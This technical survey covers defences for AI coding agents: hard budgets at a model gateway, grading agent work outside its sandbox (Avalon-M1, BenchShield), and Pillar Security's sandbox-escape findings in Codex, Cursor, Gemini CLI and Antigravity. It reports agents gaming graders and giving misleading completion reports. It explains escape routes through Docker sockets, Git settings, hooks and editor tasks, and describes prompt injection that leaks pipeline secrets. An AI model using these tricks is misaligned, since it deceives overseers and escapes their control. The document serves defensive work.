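| Cost | The harness's estimate | The gateway's count times the price, checked against the invoice | Discounts and charges that the gateway doesn't know about |
| Running time | The sandbox's clock | The host's clock | Whether the sandbox was working or idle |
| Memory | The sandbox's statistics | The host's record for the virtual machine | Which program in the sandbox used it |

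Usage figures recorded outside the sandbox measure consumption, which is what a bill should reflect, but not whether the job needed that much. A hostile harness can use tokens on pointless calls, and the gateway will count those tokens correctly.

### Hard budgets

If the gateway only counts usage, the developer learns about an expensive job afterwards. A hard budget prevents the expense because the gateway refuses any call that could exceed it. An alert is weaker protection. In the Stony Brook study, the account behind a stolen OpenAI key was emptied within a day, and the loss ended there only because the balance had run out.

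The gateway cannot simply compare past spending with the limit, since it learns the cost of a call only after the model has answered. It has to set aside the most that each call could cost before forwarding it. Let *B* be the budget, *S* the amount already spent, *R* the amount set aside for calls still in progress, and *c* the highest possible cost of the new call. The gateway forwards the call only if

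*S* + *R* + *c* ≤ *B*

When the call ends, the gateway removes its reservation from *R* and adds the actual cost to *S*.

Suppose the budget in the invented example is $15.00 and the job has spent $12.00. The next call has 60,000 input tokens and may produce up to 8,000 output tokens, so at $5 per million tokens it can cost at most $0.34. With reservations, the gateway can forward eight such calls at once, for a total of up to $2.72, but refuses a ninth. Without reservations, a hostile program could send fifty calls at once. Each would arrive while $3.00 was available, so the gateway would forward them all, and the job could cost $29.00.

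This works only if *c* is a true maximum. The gateway therefore has to count the input itself or use a safe overestimate, and set an output limit if the request has none. Some providers charge separately for extras such as web searches, so the gateway has to include their cost or refuse requests that include them.

A hard budget lets a malicious package stop the job by spending all the money. An honest agent can also run out of money just before it finishes. Giving each sandbox its own budget at least prevents one job from stopping the others. The gateway can warn the harness when little money remains, so that an honest agent can save its work, but it must not let the harness raise the limit, whatever the stated reason.

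### Interrupted streams and repeated calls

Harnesses often receive a reply as a stream while the model is still generating it, and the provider usually sends the final token count at the end. If the harness disconnects early, a gateway that waits for that count may record no usage, even though the provider may charge for the text already generated. This happens when a user presses stop, but a hostile harness could also disconnect deliberately after receiving most of each reply.

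The gateway can deal with this in three ways. It can keep reading the provider's stream after the harness disconnects, which gives an exact count, but the provider charges for text that nobody will read. It can end the call and estimate the cost from the text that has passed through. Or it can keep the whole reservation until the provider's billing records show the actual charge. The third is safest for a budget because any error makes the job look more expensive than it was. For a customer's bill, though, the gateway should correct the figure once the provider's records arrive.

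If a connection fails, the harness may send the same request again, and the provider may charge for both attempts. The gateway should assign its own identifier to every attempt and match it with the provider's. It shouldn't rely on an identifier in the request to recognise duplicates, because the harness writes that identifier and could give two different calls the same one.

### Charging a sandbox but not a process

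A gateway can identify a sandbox by its connection, as a package proxy can, and should not rely on a name in the request. Since version 0.39.0, Docker has given programs in a sandbox its name and ID as environment variables. These are convenient labels if the harness is honest, but a hostile program could send another sandbox's name and have its own usage billed to that sandbox's job.

The connection still doesn't show which process inside the sandbox made the call. The broker adds the same key to every process's calls, and other programs could copy any mark the harness put on its own calls.

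The sandbox's kernel can identify which process opened a connection and could report it to the gateway. The gateway can rely on that report only if the security contract treats the kernel as trusted, which the strictest threat model does not.

The contents and timing of calls can offer hints. In the invented example, 40 calls that each repeat and extend the same conversation would suggest an honest harness that counts poorly. Calls that continue after the agent has pushed its branch would be more suspicious. Neither pattern is proof, because a malicious program can read the conversation and imitate the harness.

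A developer who needs to know which programs incurred the model costs has to run them in separate sandboxes. In the example job, package installation and the test run don't need a model, so the developer can put them in a second sandbox that has no route to the gateway and no key at the broker. If the gateway then records 2.4 million tokens, the calls came from the agent's sandbox. A malicious package in the second sandbox could have caused them only if text it put in the test output led the agent to make them.

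## Avalon-M1 and BenchShield: deciding from outside whether a task is done

A model gateway can show what the agent in the example job spent, but not whether it fixed the failing test. The agent's evidence of a fix is a test run with an exit code of zero, which signals success, and a summary that describes the work as done. Both are claims from inside the sandbox. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) and *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describe ways to decide from outside whether a task is done. Their methods come from model training and testing, where a grader (the procedure that decides whether submitted work meets the task) runs thousands of times and agents often find ways to fool it.

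### Why "done" is a claim

Completion reports are unreliable even without an attacker. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models 69 long programming tasks and checked the code after every step. When an agent reported a step as complete and mentioned no shortcoming, the step still failed its check 57% of the time, only slightly below the 65% failure rate for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative: 26% of the steps it reported this way failed, compared with 43% of all its steps.

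Most of these agents stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one task, an agent wrote a layout engine for web pages that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Only two public tests covered those elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

If the agent is hostile, a passing test run is no better evidence than the agent's summary. The agent can edit the tests, replace the test runner or alter the shell that reports the exit code, but it may not need to. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) points out that pytest, a common Python test framework, loads files from the submission and runs the submitted code itself. That code can end the run early, interfere with a comparison or change how the framework reports failures, so even a genuine copy of pytest can return a false exit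 code.

### Avalon-M1's sandbox rules

In the Avalon-M1 project, the company General Reasoning trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The training covered 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with its own grader. It used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so the model could learn to exploit any flaw in a grader. The company audited the runs every few days and merged 305 fixes.

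The agents in a team share a root shell in a gVisor sandbox. gVisor withholds some of root's usual powers, such as setting the clock, but the agents can still rewrite almost any file, including the compilers and the program that runs their commands. Zarov and colleagues therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox. Their trusted computing base consists of gVisor's kernel, the server that manages the environment, and other outside services such as the egress proxy.

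The company keeps the reference answers on the environment server and withholds the hidden tests from the sandbox until grading. The audits found that 60 environments had returned some part of the reference to the model, usually in feedback or error messages. Others had left hidden tests where agents could find them. Those environments now copy the tests into a randomly named folder at submission and delete them afterwards. This is still a weak point because the agents have controlled that sandbox until then, and a program they left running as root could probably wait for the tests and read them.

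The environment server also checks whether the agents have replaced the tools or files used for grading. It fetches a list of these files with their change times and compares it with a list from before the agents started. It uses change time because Linux sets this from the system clock, whereas a program can set a file's modification time to any value. The agents cannot set the clock, so a replaced file will have a different change time from the one in the earlier list. The server repeats the comparison after grading, before it gives any credit.

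Some tasks require a program written from scratch in a particular language. For these, the company inspects the source code and the build before running the program, because borrowed parts may not be visible in the finished program.

Network rules are in the proxy and the surrounding cluster, where the agents cannot change them. The company found that when it closed one route to an answer, agents often took another. After it removed the later history from the repositories in one environment, 24 of 66 audited sessions fetched the repository or the finished fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Blocking GitHub would not be enough, since a package registry may offer a later version of the same project that contains the fix. The proxy can therefore block that project while allowing the rest of the registry.

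Finally, a log outside the sandbox records every tool call. The company can search it for commands that changed system folders, which helps cover a gap in the file check.

### The circularity argument

The tool that lists files runs inside the sandbox, so an agent with root access could replace it with a version that leaves out the agent's changes. Checking the tool's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, isn't reliable either if the hash is calculated in the same sandbox, because the agent may have replaced the program that calculates it. Any other checker added inside the sandbox could be replaced in the same way.

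Suppose the developer in the example job asks the sandbox for the hash of its test runner and receives the correct value. This is no evidence that the runner is unmodified, because anyone can calculate the correct hash from a clean copy, and a hostile sandbox would do so.

Uploading a fresh checker doesn't help either. Zarov and colleagues note that a process with root access controls the shell that starts the checker and can restore clean files while the checker runs.

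Their file check still makes cheating harder. It covers the folders that contain the checking tools, so it would detect a crude replacement, and only a coordinated replacement of several tools would go undetected. The company has not seen such an attack in its runs and relies on the outside log to find one. But if a command ran a program the agent wrote, the log may not show which files the command changed.

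To avoid this circularity, someone has to examine the files with tools the agent never controlled. The host could pause the sandbox and let another machine read a copy of its disk. For most coding jobs, it is simpler to grade the work outside the sandbox, without using its tools.

### Where to run the grader

Zarov and colleagues discuss several places to run submitted code. One is a jail, a restricted area for a single program within the sandbox.

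| Where the submitted code runs | What this protects | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| In a jail in the agent's sandbox | Other files, while the code runs | A root agent may have altered the jail or the tools around it |
| In the agent's sandbox, as a user with few rights | The result and the expected answers | A root agent may have altered the runner or left a program running |
| In a separate grading sandbox | The tests and runner from everything the agent did earlier | A second environment to maintain, and the submitted code may itself be hostile |
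| On the server with the reference answers | Grading from any tampering in the sandbox | Hostile code runs beside the answers, with network access, on a server that all sessions share |

They reject the server because of that last risk. They also consider a jail, a restricted user or a separate sandbox insufficient alone, because these limit what a program can do but not what it contains. A program that is supposed to be written from scratch could contain a built-in table of answers. This objection matters less for the example job, which only requires a working fix and doesn't restrict how the agent writes it, and a separate sandbox is the best choice there.

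Zeng and colleagues use one for every step. Their grader rebuilds the program from source instead of using a binary the agent left behind. It runs the program as a user who cannot read the expected answers or write the score. They added several of these protections after attacking their own early graders. In one attack, a background process changed the result file to a pass. The score now travels through a channel the agent cannot write to.

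The drawbacks of separate grading are modest. Harbor (2026), a framework for running agent tests, added it as an option in May 2026. With this option, the grader receives only the files declared in the task, so anything else the agent set up, such as a running database, is missing.

### When grading itself breaks

A grader can crash, run out of time or lose one of its protections, and a hostile submission may be able to cause any of these. Continuing to grade after such a failure is dangerous. In one Avalon-M1 environment, agents had to write a database server in Rust, and one team's server secretly started a Python program that did the work. A jail should have prevented this, but it had never worked in that environment, and the grader had run submissions as root without it, giving no warning.

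Stopping with an error creates a different problem, because an agent that expected a bad grade could disable the jail to avoid being graded. The company therefore grades the submission anyway and records the jail's failure with the result. It also tries to avoid false zeros, where a broken grader reports a failure that training then treats as real.

A developer deciding whether to merge code should be stricter, since wrongly passing code usually does more harm than a delay. Zeng and colleagues give no credit if the build fails, grading takes too long or fewer tests run than expected. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of engineering judgement, discards attempts that end in an infrastructure error and runs them again.

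For the example job, grading should have three possible results: pass, fail and no result. Only a pass should allow the merge. Retries should also be limited. Suppose a hostile patch passes one time in four and crashes the grader otherwise. If grading is retried after every crash, the patch has a 58% chance of passing within three tries. A crash after the patch has started running should therefore count as a failure, and the developer should retry only if the fault came earlier.

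### BenchShield's lifecycle rules

A separate grader is useful only if nothing else lets the agent influence the score. BenchShield is software that surrounds a test of an agent and records how the score came about. Zheng and colleagues trust the evaluation host, its operating system and container software, and a few reusable components that record events, isolate the grader and derive a verdict. They treat the agent and its workspace as hostile. BenchShield also uses language models as auditors. These are outside the trusted computing base and can label a run but cannot change the recorded events.

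BenchShield divides a run into setup, the agent's work, handover of the result, grading, score collection, and the release of logs and feedback. It applies seven rules, which the table illustrates with the example job.

| Rule | How the example job could break it |
|---|---|
| Protected information stays hidden from the agent | The agent reads the hidden tests |
| The agent cannot control the grader's files | The agent replaces the test runner |
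| Only declared work reaches the grader | A stored build file arrives along with the patch |
| The score comes from the grader | The server reads the result from a file the agent can edit |
| A failure never becomes a pass | The test run crashes and counts as a success |
| Logs and leftover files reveal nothing to later runs | An error message shows the next agent a hidden test |
| An accepted result means what the task intended | The patch recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer |

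Zheng and colleagues wrote the first six rules as a formal model. They used a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach, to confirm that safe configurations obey the rules and still let an honest agent finish. This verifies the model but not the containers, so BenchShield also has to collect evidence from each run. The seventh rule is about meaning, which isolation alone cannot enforce.

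One recorded run shows why a separate grader is not enough. The agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker. The grader was isolated and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the submitted file contained a setting that turned off part of the proof checker, so the grader accepted an invalid proof. The equivalent in the example job would be a patch that changes the test runner's settings.

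### Exposed paths and proven use

A task may have a flaw that a particular agent never uses. In another task, agents had to decide which telecom billing records belonged to the same customer, and the answers were available in a public repository. One agent worked out the answers from the records, while another downloaded them. Both received full marks, so neither the score nor the presence of the flaw could show which agent had cheated.

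BenchShield therefore searches the task's files for possible routes before a run, then looks during the run for evidence that the agent took one. It gives one of four verdicts. "Checked" means the evidence satisfies the rules. "VectorExposed" means a route exists but nothing shows that the agent used it. "AgentViolation" means the agent used a forbidden route or tried to. "Inconclusive" means the evidence is missing or contradictory.

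An attempt counts even if it earns no credit. In one run, the service that manages the containers accepted requests from inside a container without requiring a login. The agent used it to place an answer in a protected folder, but the grader rejected the answer. The flaw was in the hosting system, so inspecting the task's files could not have revealed it.

In the example job, a test file that the agent can edit is an exposed path. A change to that file in the code host's comparison proves that something in the sandbox used the path, but not which program did. The developer should close the path either way, but has reason to suspect this particular patch only if the file changed.

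### How well BenchShield works

Zheng and colleagues assembled 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones, and three annotators reviewed each run. They found that 314 contained reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The collection includes exploits that people deliberately prompted, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cheat. The typical first attempt at reward hacking came 60% of the way through a run, after legitimate work, so a check at the start would have missed it.

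BenchShield used only the task files and found the complete route for 77% to 100% of the exploits, depending on the benchmark. BenchJack, an earlier scanner, found 23% to 94%. Both ranges combine results from five trials. BenchShield averaged 66% to 95% in a single trial.

To test the evidence from actual runs, the researchers tried to run each of 60 tasks in three ways. Of the 180 combinations, 144 were possible.

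| Kind of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with no exposed path | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, with an exposed path | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replay of a known exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

The reported accuracy of 96% leaves out the 18 inconclusive runs. If they count as errors, accuracy falls to 84%. For a developer deciding whether to merge, an inconclusive verdict is safe because it withholds approval. No exploit received "Checked", which is also encouraging. But the exploits replayed attacks that the annotators had already identified, so the results may not carry over to new attacks.

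On a separate sample of 40 runs, a model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the score identified reward hacking correctly in 36% of cases. Random guessing would probably have done better, so the prompt or the choice of cases may have contributed. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much a transcript can reveal.

BenchShield can also miss commands the agent ran if the harness is hostile, because it relies on the tool calls that the harness reports, and a replaced harness could leave some out. Its records of what reached the grader and where the score came from don't depend on those reports, so they are the stronger evidence under the strictest threat model.

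The study also estimates that a separate grading environment would have closed the routes in 82% to 95% of the tasks that broke each of the first four rules. Running the agent as a user with few permissions would have closed about half of the routes for the first two. No form of isolation would have helped with failures that became passes, or with results that did not mean what the task intended. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers traced old exploits without letting agents look for new routes, and Avalon-M1's agents often found one.

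### A clean machine for the example job

Clean-room grading means testing the submitted patch on a new machine that receives nothing else from the agent's sandbox. For the example job, a server outside the sandbox could do this in five steps:

1. Take the patch from the code host, so that the tests cover the same change that the reviewer sees. The server should compare the files using its own Git settings, a precaution that *sudo L7* also takes, because the repository's settings could hide a change.
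2. Start a new machine from an image made before the job, with the original code, tests and test runner.
3. Apply the patch, then restore the original tests and their settings. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for training, which restores protected test files so that an agent's edits cannot affect the score. The reviewer should see any attempted change to these files.
4. Run the failing test without the patch to confirm that it fails, then run all the tests with the patch and check that none are missing.
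5. Record the result outside the machine and destroy the machine.

The machine also needs the new package, and can use the registry proxy to install the version specified in the patch. It should then lose its network connection before the tests start. It should never hold any keys.

This makes collusion in the old sandbox much less useful, because an altered runner or a false log never reaches the new machine. But the patch and the package do reach it, and if either is hostile, the tricks Hu and colleagues describe can still work there.

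The remedy is to keep the comparison separate from the code under test. Hu and colleagues built a stricter grader that calls the submitted function in a separate process and compares the returned value with the expected one as text. If the code ends the process early, the test fails because there is no value to compare. In the example job, the server could send inputs to the clean machine and compare the answers itself, so the expected values never enter the machine. This works well for a function with clear inputs and outputs, but converting a large test suite would take much more effort, so a developer might do it only for the test that the job is about.

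Running the tests on a clean machine can also lead to honest work being rejected. If the agent installed a system library by hand and forgot to declare it, the tests pass in the sandbox and fail on the new machine. This failure is useful because the fix would probably have failed for other developers too.

### What a pass leaves open

Even a trustworthy pass shows only that the code gave the expected results in those tests. In one Avalon-M1 environment, agents had to write a C compiler. They could see the test programs, so the grader changed the names and spacing in each program to catch memorised answers. One agent built a table of answers that ignored names and spacing. The table handled all 518 altered programs correctly and scored 1,247 points, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. When the company also varied the structure of the programs, the table failed on 98.6% of them.

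A patch in the example job could likewise handle the failing test's input as a special case and leave the bug in place. Testing with new inputs, chosen after the agent has finished, would probably reveal this.

Working code may also be the wrong solution. In *sudo L7*, a user asked for a feature that lets donors split their donations between charities. Claude Opus 5.5 built it and the code passed 267 tests, but the tests could not show that the app already had the feature.

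Ordinary tests also don't check for harm. A patch can fix the bug and also weaken a login check, or add a file that a tool on the developer's computer later runs. A second model can help find such changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that looked for signs of reward hacking in submissions that had passed their tests.

Some evidence suggests that models can judge code about as consistently as people. In a study for *sudo L7*, three models agreed with an engineer on 85% to 86% of individual judgements, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. But where the models were unanimous, both engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. The study also did not test patches written to deceive a reviewer. A hostile patch can contain comments aimed at the model, as in NVIDIA's attack on Codex, so the model's approval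 does not show that the patch is harmless. Its warnings can still direct a human reviewer to suspicious lines.

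## Pillar Security's seven findings: files the host later trusts

A patch that passes every test on a clean machine can still add a file that a program on the developer's computer later runs. Development tools routinely run project files. An editor may start the Python interpreter it finds in a project, and Git may start a helper program named in the repository's settings. An agent that can write only inside the project folder can therefore still affect what happens outside it.

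In July 2026, the company Pillar Security published a series on this problem. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways past the limits of four products: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed within its limits and wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe.

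| Finding | Product | Trusted component outside the sandbox | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox profile | Antigravity | The macOS service that starts applications | Google accepted the report as valid but downgraded it |
| Docker socket | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker Desktop's background service | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-73218); OpenAI and the Gemini CLI team did not treat it as a vulnerability |
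| Python environment | Cursor | The editor's Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 (CVE-2026-73217) |
| Renamed Git directory | Cursor | The editor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0; still awaiting a CVE number in July |
| Command approved by name | Codex CLI | Git, the next time the developer uses it | Fixed in 0.95.0; no CVE number |
| Hook settings | Cursor | The editor's hook engine | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
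| Editor task | Antigravity | The editor's task runner | Google accepted the report as valid but downgraded it |

Pillar mostly demonstrated these attacks by giving the agent the hostile instruction directly. It gives no success rates for instructions hidden in a README or a web page, and reports no attacks on real users. Pillar also sells software that monitors this kind of handoff, so it has an interest in making the problem look common. But the findings are solid: Cursor or OpenAI patched five of them, and Google accepted the other two as valid.

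The researchers' attacks begin with a model that follows a hostile instruction, while the unmodified harness works as its developers intended. An attacker who controlled the harness in Cursor or Antigravity would not need these attacks, because the harness is part of an editor that already runs on the host.

### A profile that allowed everything else

Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, takes its rules from a profile, which also sets whether actions it doesn't list are allowed or denied. *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the profile in Antigravity build 1.15.8 allowed them.

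One service the agent could reach was Launch Services, which starts macOS applications outside the agent's sandbox. To prevent escapes this way, macOS tags the files that a sandboxed process creates, and Launch Services refuses to run a tagged file. But some kinds of file cannot hold the tag, and Antigravity's profile let the agent use them. Lisichkin used such a file to start a program outside the sandbox. Apple had fixed a similar escape in 2023, but the profile allowed operations that made the fix irrelevant.

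Adding a rule for this route would leave the next one open, because anyone writing a profile that allows by default has to think of every dangerous feature in macOS. A profile that refuses by default is safer because a forgotten entry breaks a feature and somebody notices. It also takes more work, and Lisichkin expects developers to spend a week tracing mysterious hangs. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all had profiles that refuse by default, and these blocked the route through Launch Services.

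### Project settings that run commands

A hook is a command that a harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the end of the agent's turn. Claude Code can read hooks from a settings file in the project, and Cursor accepted the same file for compatibility. Cohen (2026) found in *The hook was already in the workspace* that Cursor's agent could write this file from inside the sandbox. When the agent's turn ended, Cursor ran the hook on the host with the user's permissions and without asking for approval.

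Cursor treated the file as ordinary project data even though it contained a command. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a malicious project could also supply the file, so the flaw did not depend on the agent writing it. Cohen recommends that an editor ask before running such a hook and show the command and the file it came from. He prefers the stronger fix of running hooks under the same sandbox and policy as the agent's other commands.

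Such files are difficult to protect by name. Cursor had fixed one escape through Git's settings in version 2.5, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026). Its sandbox blocked writes to the Git settings file at the usual path, but Git also lets a repository keep its settings in a folder with another name. Cohen (2026) used such a folder in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*. Cursor's Git extension detected the new repository and ran Git to check its status. Git then started a helper program specified in the folder's settings. The extension runs outside the sandbox, so the helper did too.

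Codex later turned out to have a closely related flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*, Codex collected information about a repository without turning off the same Git feature, so a helper could run outside the sandbox without approval. An ordinary clone does not copy a repository's local Git settings, so an attacker would have to deliver the repository another way, such as in an archive.

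Cursor's Python extension runs each interpreter it finds in a project to get its version. It identifies a Python environment by the files in the folder, whatever the folder is called. In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026), the extension ran the researcher's program from folders called `data_cache` and `build_output`, so a rule against writing to folders with the usual names would not have prevented this.

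Antigravity blocked writes to several sensitive files in the editor's settings folder, but not to the one that defines tasks, which the editor can run automatically when a folder opens. The agent could leave a command there that ran on the host after the user restarted Antigravity and reopened the project. The session log might show only the agent's file writes, because the harmful command ran later and through another program.

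Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, argues that adding the missing file to the list would repeat the original mistake. Even a list of permitted files would control only what the agent writes, so he wants the editor to stop automatically running settings that an agent wrote. This is a better fix because it applies when the file becomes dangerous, but the editor would then need a reliable way to tell which files the agent wrote.

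### Commands approved by name

Codex CLI had a list of supposedly safe commands that could run without the user's approval and outside the sandbox. The list included `git show`, which normally displays a commit. Fogel (2026), in *GitPwned*, found the command also has an option to write its output to a file. Through an injected instruction, an attacker could use this option to change the repository's Git settings so that Git would run the attacker's program the next time the developer compared two versions of the code.

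Codex checked the command's name but not its options. The list also determined whether the sandbox applied, so a single wrong entry removed both protections. In a similar earlier flaw, Codex used a working directory chosen by the model to determine where the model could write. In both cases, the model's output determined how much protection applied to its own actions.

Fogel reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd's staff could not reproduce it at first because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a refusal is a matter of chance, and that nothing else would stop the command if the model complied. If a model refused nine times out of ten, for example, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accepted the report, rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 and released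 a fix four weeks after the first submission.

Codex now checks Git commands' options and any settings they override, according to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database. Anything that is not read-only needs approval. This keeps routine commands quick, but OpenAI has to understand every relevant Git option, and Codex has to interpret each command correctly. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* records a separate flaw in how Codex handles special characters on machines with Git and PowerShell.

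Fogel's simplest alternative is to remove Git from the list, though every Git command would then need an approval prompt. Another option is to skip the prompt but keep the sandbox. If the kernel blocked writes, a command that only reads files would be little affected, and one that tried to write would fail.

### A privileged service on the same machine

Docker Desktop, which developers use to run containers, includes a background service that can share the user's home folder with a container. Programs send it requests through a socket, a local connection point that appears as a file. The sandbox profiles of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI restricted the agent's own process but not what this service would do at the agent's request. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, used the service to read and write the whole home folder, including SSH keys.

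The agent could reach the socket only if the user had given its sandbox network access, because macOS treats the connection as a network operation. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) adds that Cursor was vulnerable only on Macs with both Docker Desktop and the separate Dev Containers CLI. So the flaw probably affected fewer people than you would expect from Lisichkin's statement that Docker is on "basically every Mac" with one of these agents.

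The fix is to keep the Docker socket out of the sandbox unless a job needs it. For those jobs, the developer can run a second Docker service in a virtual machine that does not share the home folder. A malicious package could still misuse that service, but it would find none of the developer's other files there.

### How the vendors responded

Cursor patched all four findings in its product. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) gives the Python flaw a score of 7.7 out of 10, the same as the Docker flaw. The hook flaw scored 8.5. Cursor fixed the Docker flaw even though exploiting it required the user to turn on network access.

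Google praised both Antigravity reports but downgraded them as difficult to exploit. For the sandbox profile, it pointed out that an attacker would need social engineering, or a user who trusts a repository with a hidden instruction. The attack also worked only if the user had turned off Secure Mode, a stricter setting that is on by default, and had let Antigravity run every command without asking. Lisichkin answers that people let it do so when they tire of approving commands, and that they turn on the sandbox so that they can stop worrying. He has a point, given how readily Claude Code's users approved requests, but a flaw that requires two risky settings is still less urgent than one that affects everybody.

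Google's argument is weaker for the task finding, which bypassed Secure Mode. The user only had to restart the editor and reopen the project, which developers do anyway. Pillar lists no fix for either Antigravity finding.

Difficulty in getting the model to obey is a good reason to fix another bug first. But the strictest threat model assumes the agent is already hostile, so this difficulty is irrelevant to whether the sandbox is secure. The sandbox fails if a hostile agent can reach the host, and in both Antigravity findings it could.

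OpenAI agreed that the Docker route was not intended behaviour and paid Lisichkin for the report. It classed the report as informational, without a CVE number, because the problem depends on the user's configuration. OpenAI says that under Codex's current permissions, a proxy blocks such sockets unless the active profile explicitly allows them. If that works as described, OpenAI's position is reasonable for the current version, because the user has to allow the socket deliberately. But the user may not realise that access to Docker can mean access to the whole home folder, so Codex should explain this when they add the permission.

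The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already describes the risk. A documented exception can be a legitimate part of a security contract, as SideKernel's exception for the shared folder is. But a developer who reads that the agent can write only to the project will reasonably expect this to be true while Docker is running, so the documentation has to state the exception and its consequence beside that promise.

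### From one pipeline stage to the next

In an automated pipeline, the program that trusts the agent's work is often the next stage. Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds AI agents for security testing, tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vendors' own repositories. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes one of the attacks, in which a stranger opens a pull request with a bug report containing a few commands. The agent reads the report and gets approval for the commands because they look safe. The pipeline then posts their output on the pull request.

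Allowing commands that only read data and publishing the agent's output could each be reasonable alone, since reading changes nothing and the output is useful to the maintainers. Together they caused Anthropic's pipeline to reveal secrets. Anthropic fixed each route that Meged reported and paid him, but he kept finding others. By the last round, he could recover secrets without connecting to an outside machine, writing a file or leaving a log entry, so monitoring for those would not have revealed the theft.

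In Google's pipeline, Gemini CLI ran the command without enforcing a restriction that the operator had configured. Meged used the configuration that Google's documentation recommended for pipelines that process untrusted text. Google's advisory has the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Reading the settings would not have revealed this flaw, because they included the restriction. An operator can test a restriction by attempting the forbidden action in a test pipeline and checking from outside whether it succeeded.

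OpenAI's Codex protects a list of paths in its sandbox. But if several stages share a workspace, one stage can leave something there that the next treats as trusted context. Suppose one stage of the example job fixes the test, and another writes the pull request and holds the token for pushing. A malicious package in the first stage could change the project's instructions to the agent, and the second stage would read them with the token available. The second stage should therefore start from a fresh copy of the repository, take only the patch from the first, and treat that patch as data, loading no instructions from it.

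Most of what Help Net Security reports comes from Meged himself. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) covers his August talk at the Black Hat security conference and reports that he stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories. Help Net Security reports stolen secrets only from Anthropic's pipeline, so it is less clear what he obtained from the other two vendors.

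Meged recommends checking a result again whenever a later stage uses it, since an earlier label such as "read-only" may not fit the new use. He advises teams to trace every path from the agent's output to a stage with different privileges. The Nx team's title check, which could start the publishing job, would have been a good place to begin. Meged also argues that paying a bounty for each bypass encourages vendors to treat the underlying problem as closed. He considers Google's name for its change, "Update to the Trust Model", a more accurate description of what needed fixing.

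### Defences on the developer's machine

Lisichkin concludes that a sandbox which shares the host's kernel is the wrong design for coding agents. A microVM would probably have stopped the attacks through Launch Services and the Docker socket, as long as nobody shared that socket with the microVM. The other five attacks work through the project folder. If a microVM shares that folder with the host, as SideKernel does, a vulnerable editor or an ordinary Git command on the host can still run the agent's files, so the developer also has to control what happens to those files.

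#### Blocking writes to configuration files

NVIDIA's three mandatory controls limit network access, block writes outside the project, and stop the agent from changing agent or editor configuration anywhere, even inside the project. The editor must not offer the user a way to approve such a configuration change. Only the user may edit these files, by hand. NVIDIA wants the operating system, not the harness, to enforce the limits so that they also cover any program that a command launches.

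This rule would have stopped the hook and task attacks if it had covered the right files, but it also prevents the agent from setting up an editor or adding a hook when the developer asks. Some files that the agent needs to edit can also run commands. In the example job, the agent has to add a package to the project's list of dependencies, and in many JavaScript projects the same file can define scripts that run during installation. Blocking writes to that file would prevent the fix, but allowing them lets the agent add a command that runs when the developer next installs the project.

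#### Confining the helper programs

NVIDIA also recommends running the whole editor in the sandbox, along with its hooks, tools and start-up scripts, preferably under a separate user account. This removes the need to predict which helper will run which file. If Cursor's Python extension had run under the agent's limits, Lisichkin's program would still have started, but with no more access than the agent already had.

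But developers use their editors for more than the agent's work. An editor may need a debugger, a signing key or a second project, and it can't use any of these unless they are available inside the sandbox, where a malicious package can use them too. The sandbox also doesn't protect a developer who runs Git on the same folder from an ordinary terminal, because Git still applies the repository's settings with the developer's full permissions.

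Editors can reduce this drawback by confining only the programs that start automatically. Cohen suggests that the Git extension turn off helper programs while it looks for repositories and ask the user before trusting a new repository. Such prompts are useful only if they are rare. NVIDIA wants a separate approval for every action that would break the isolation. To limit requests, it would let the agent edit ordinary project files freely. It also wants a fixed list of files that remain forbidden even if the user approves access.

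#### Recording which files the agent created

Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file. An editor could then open a task the user wrote as usual but refuse to run one the agent wrote. Pillar's own product takes this approach by recording what the agent wrote, which program read it and whether anything ran as a result.

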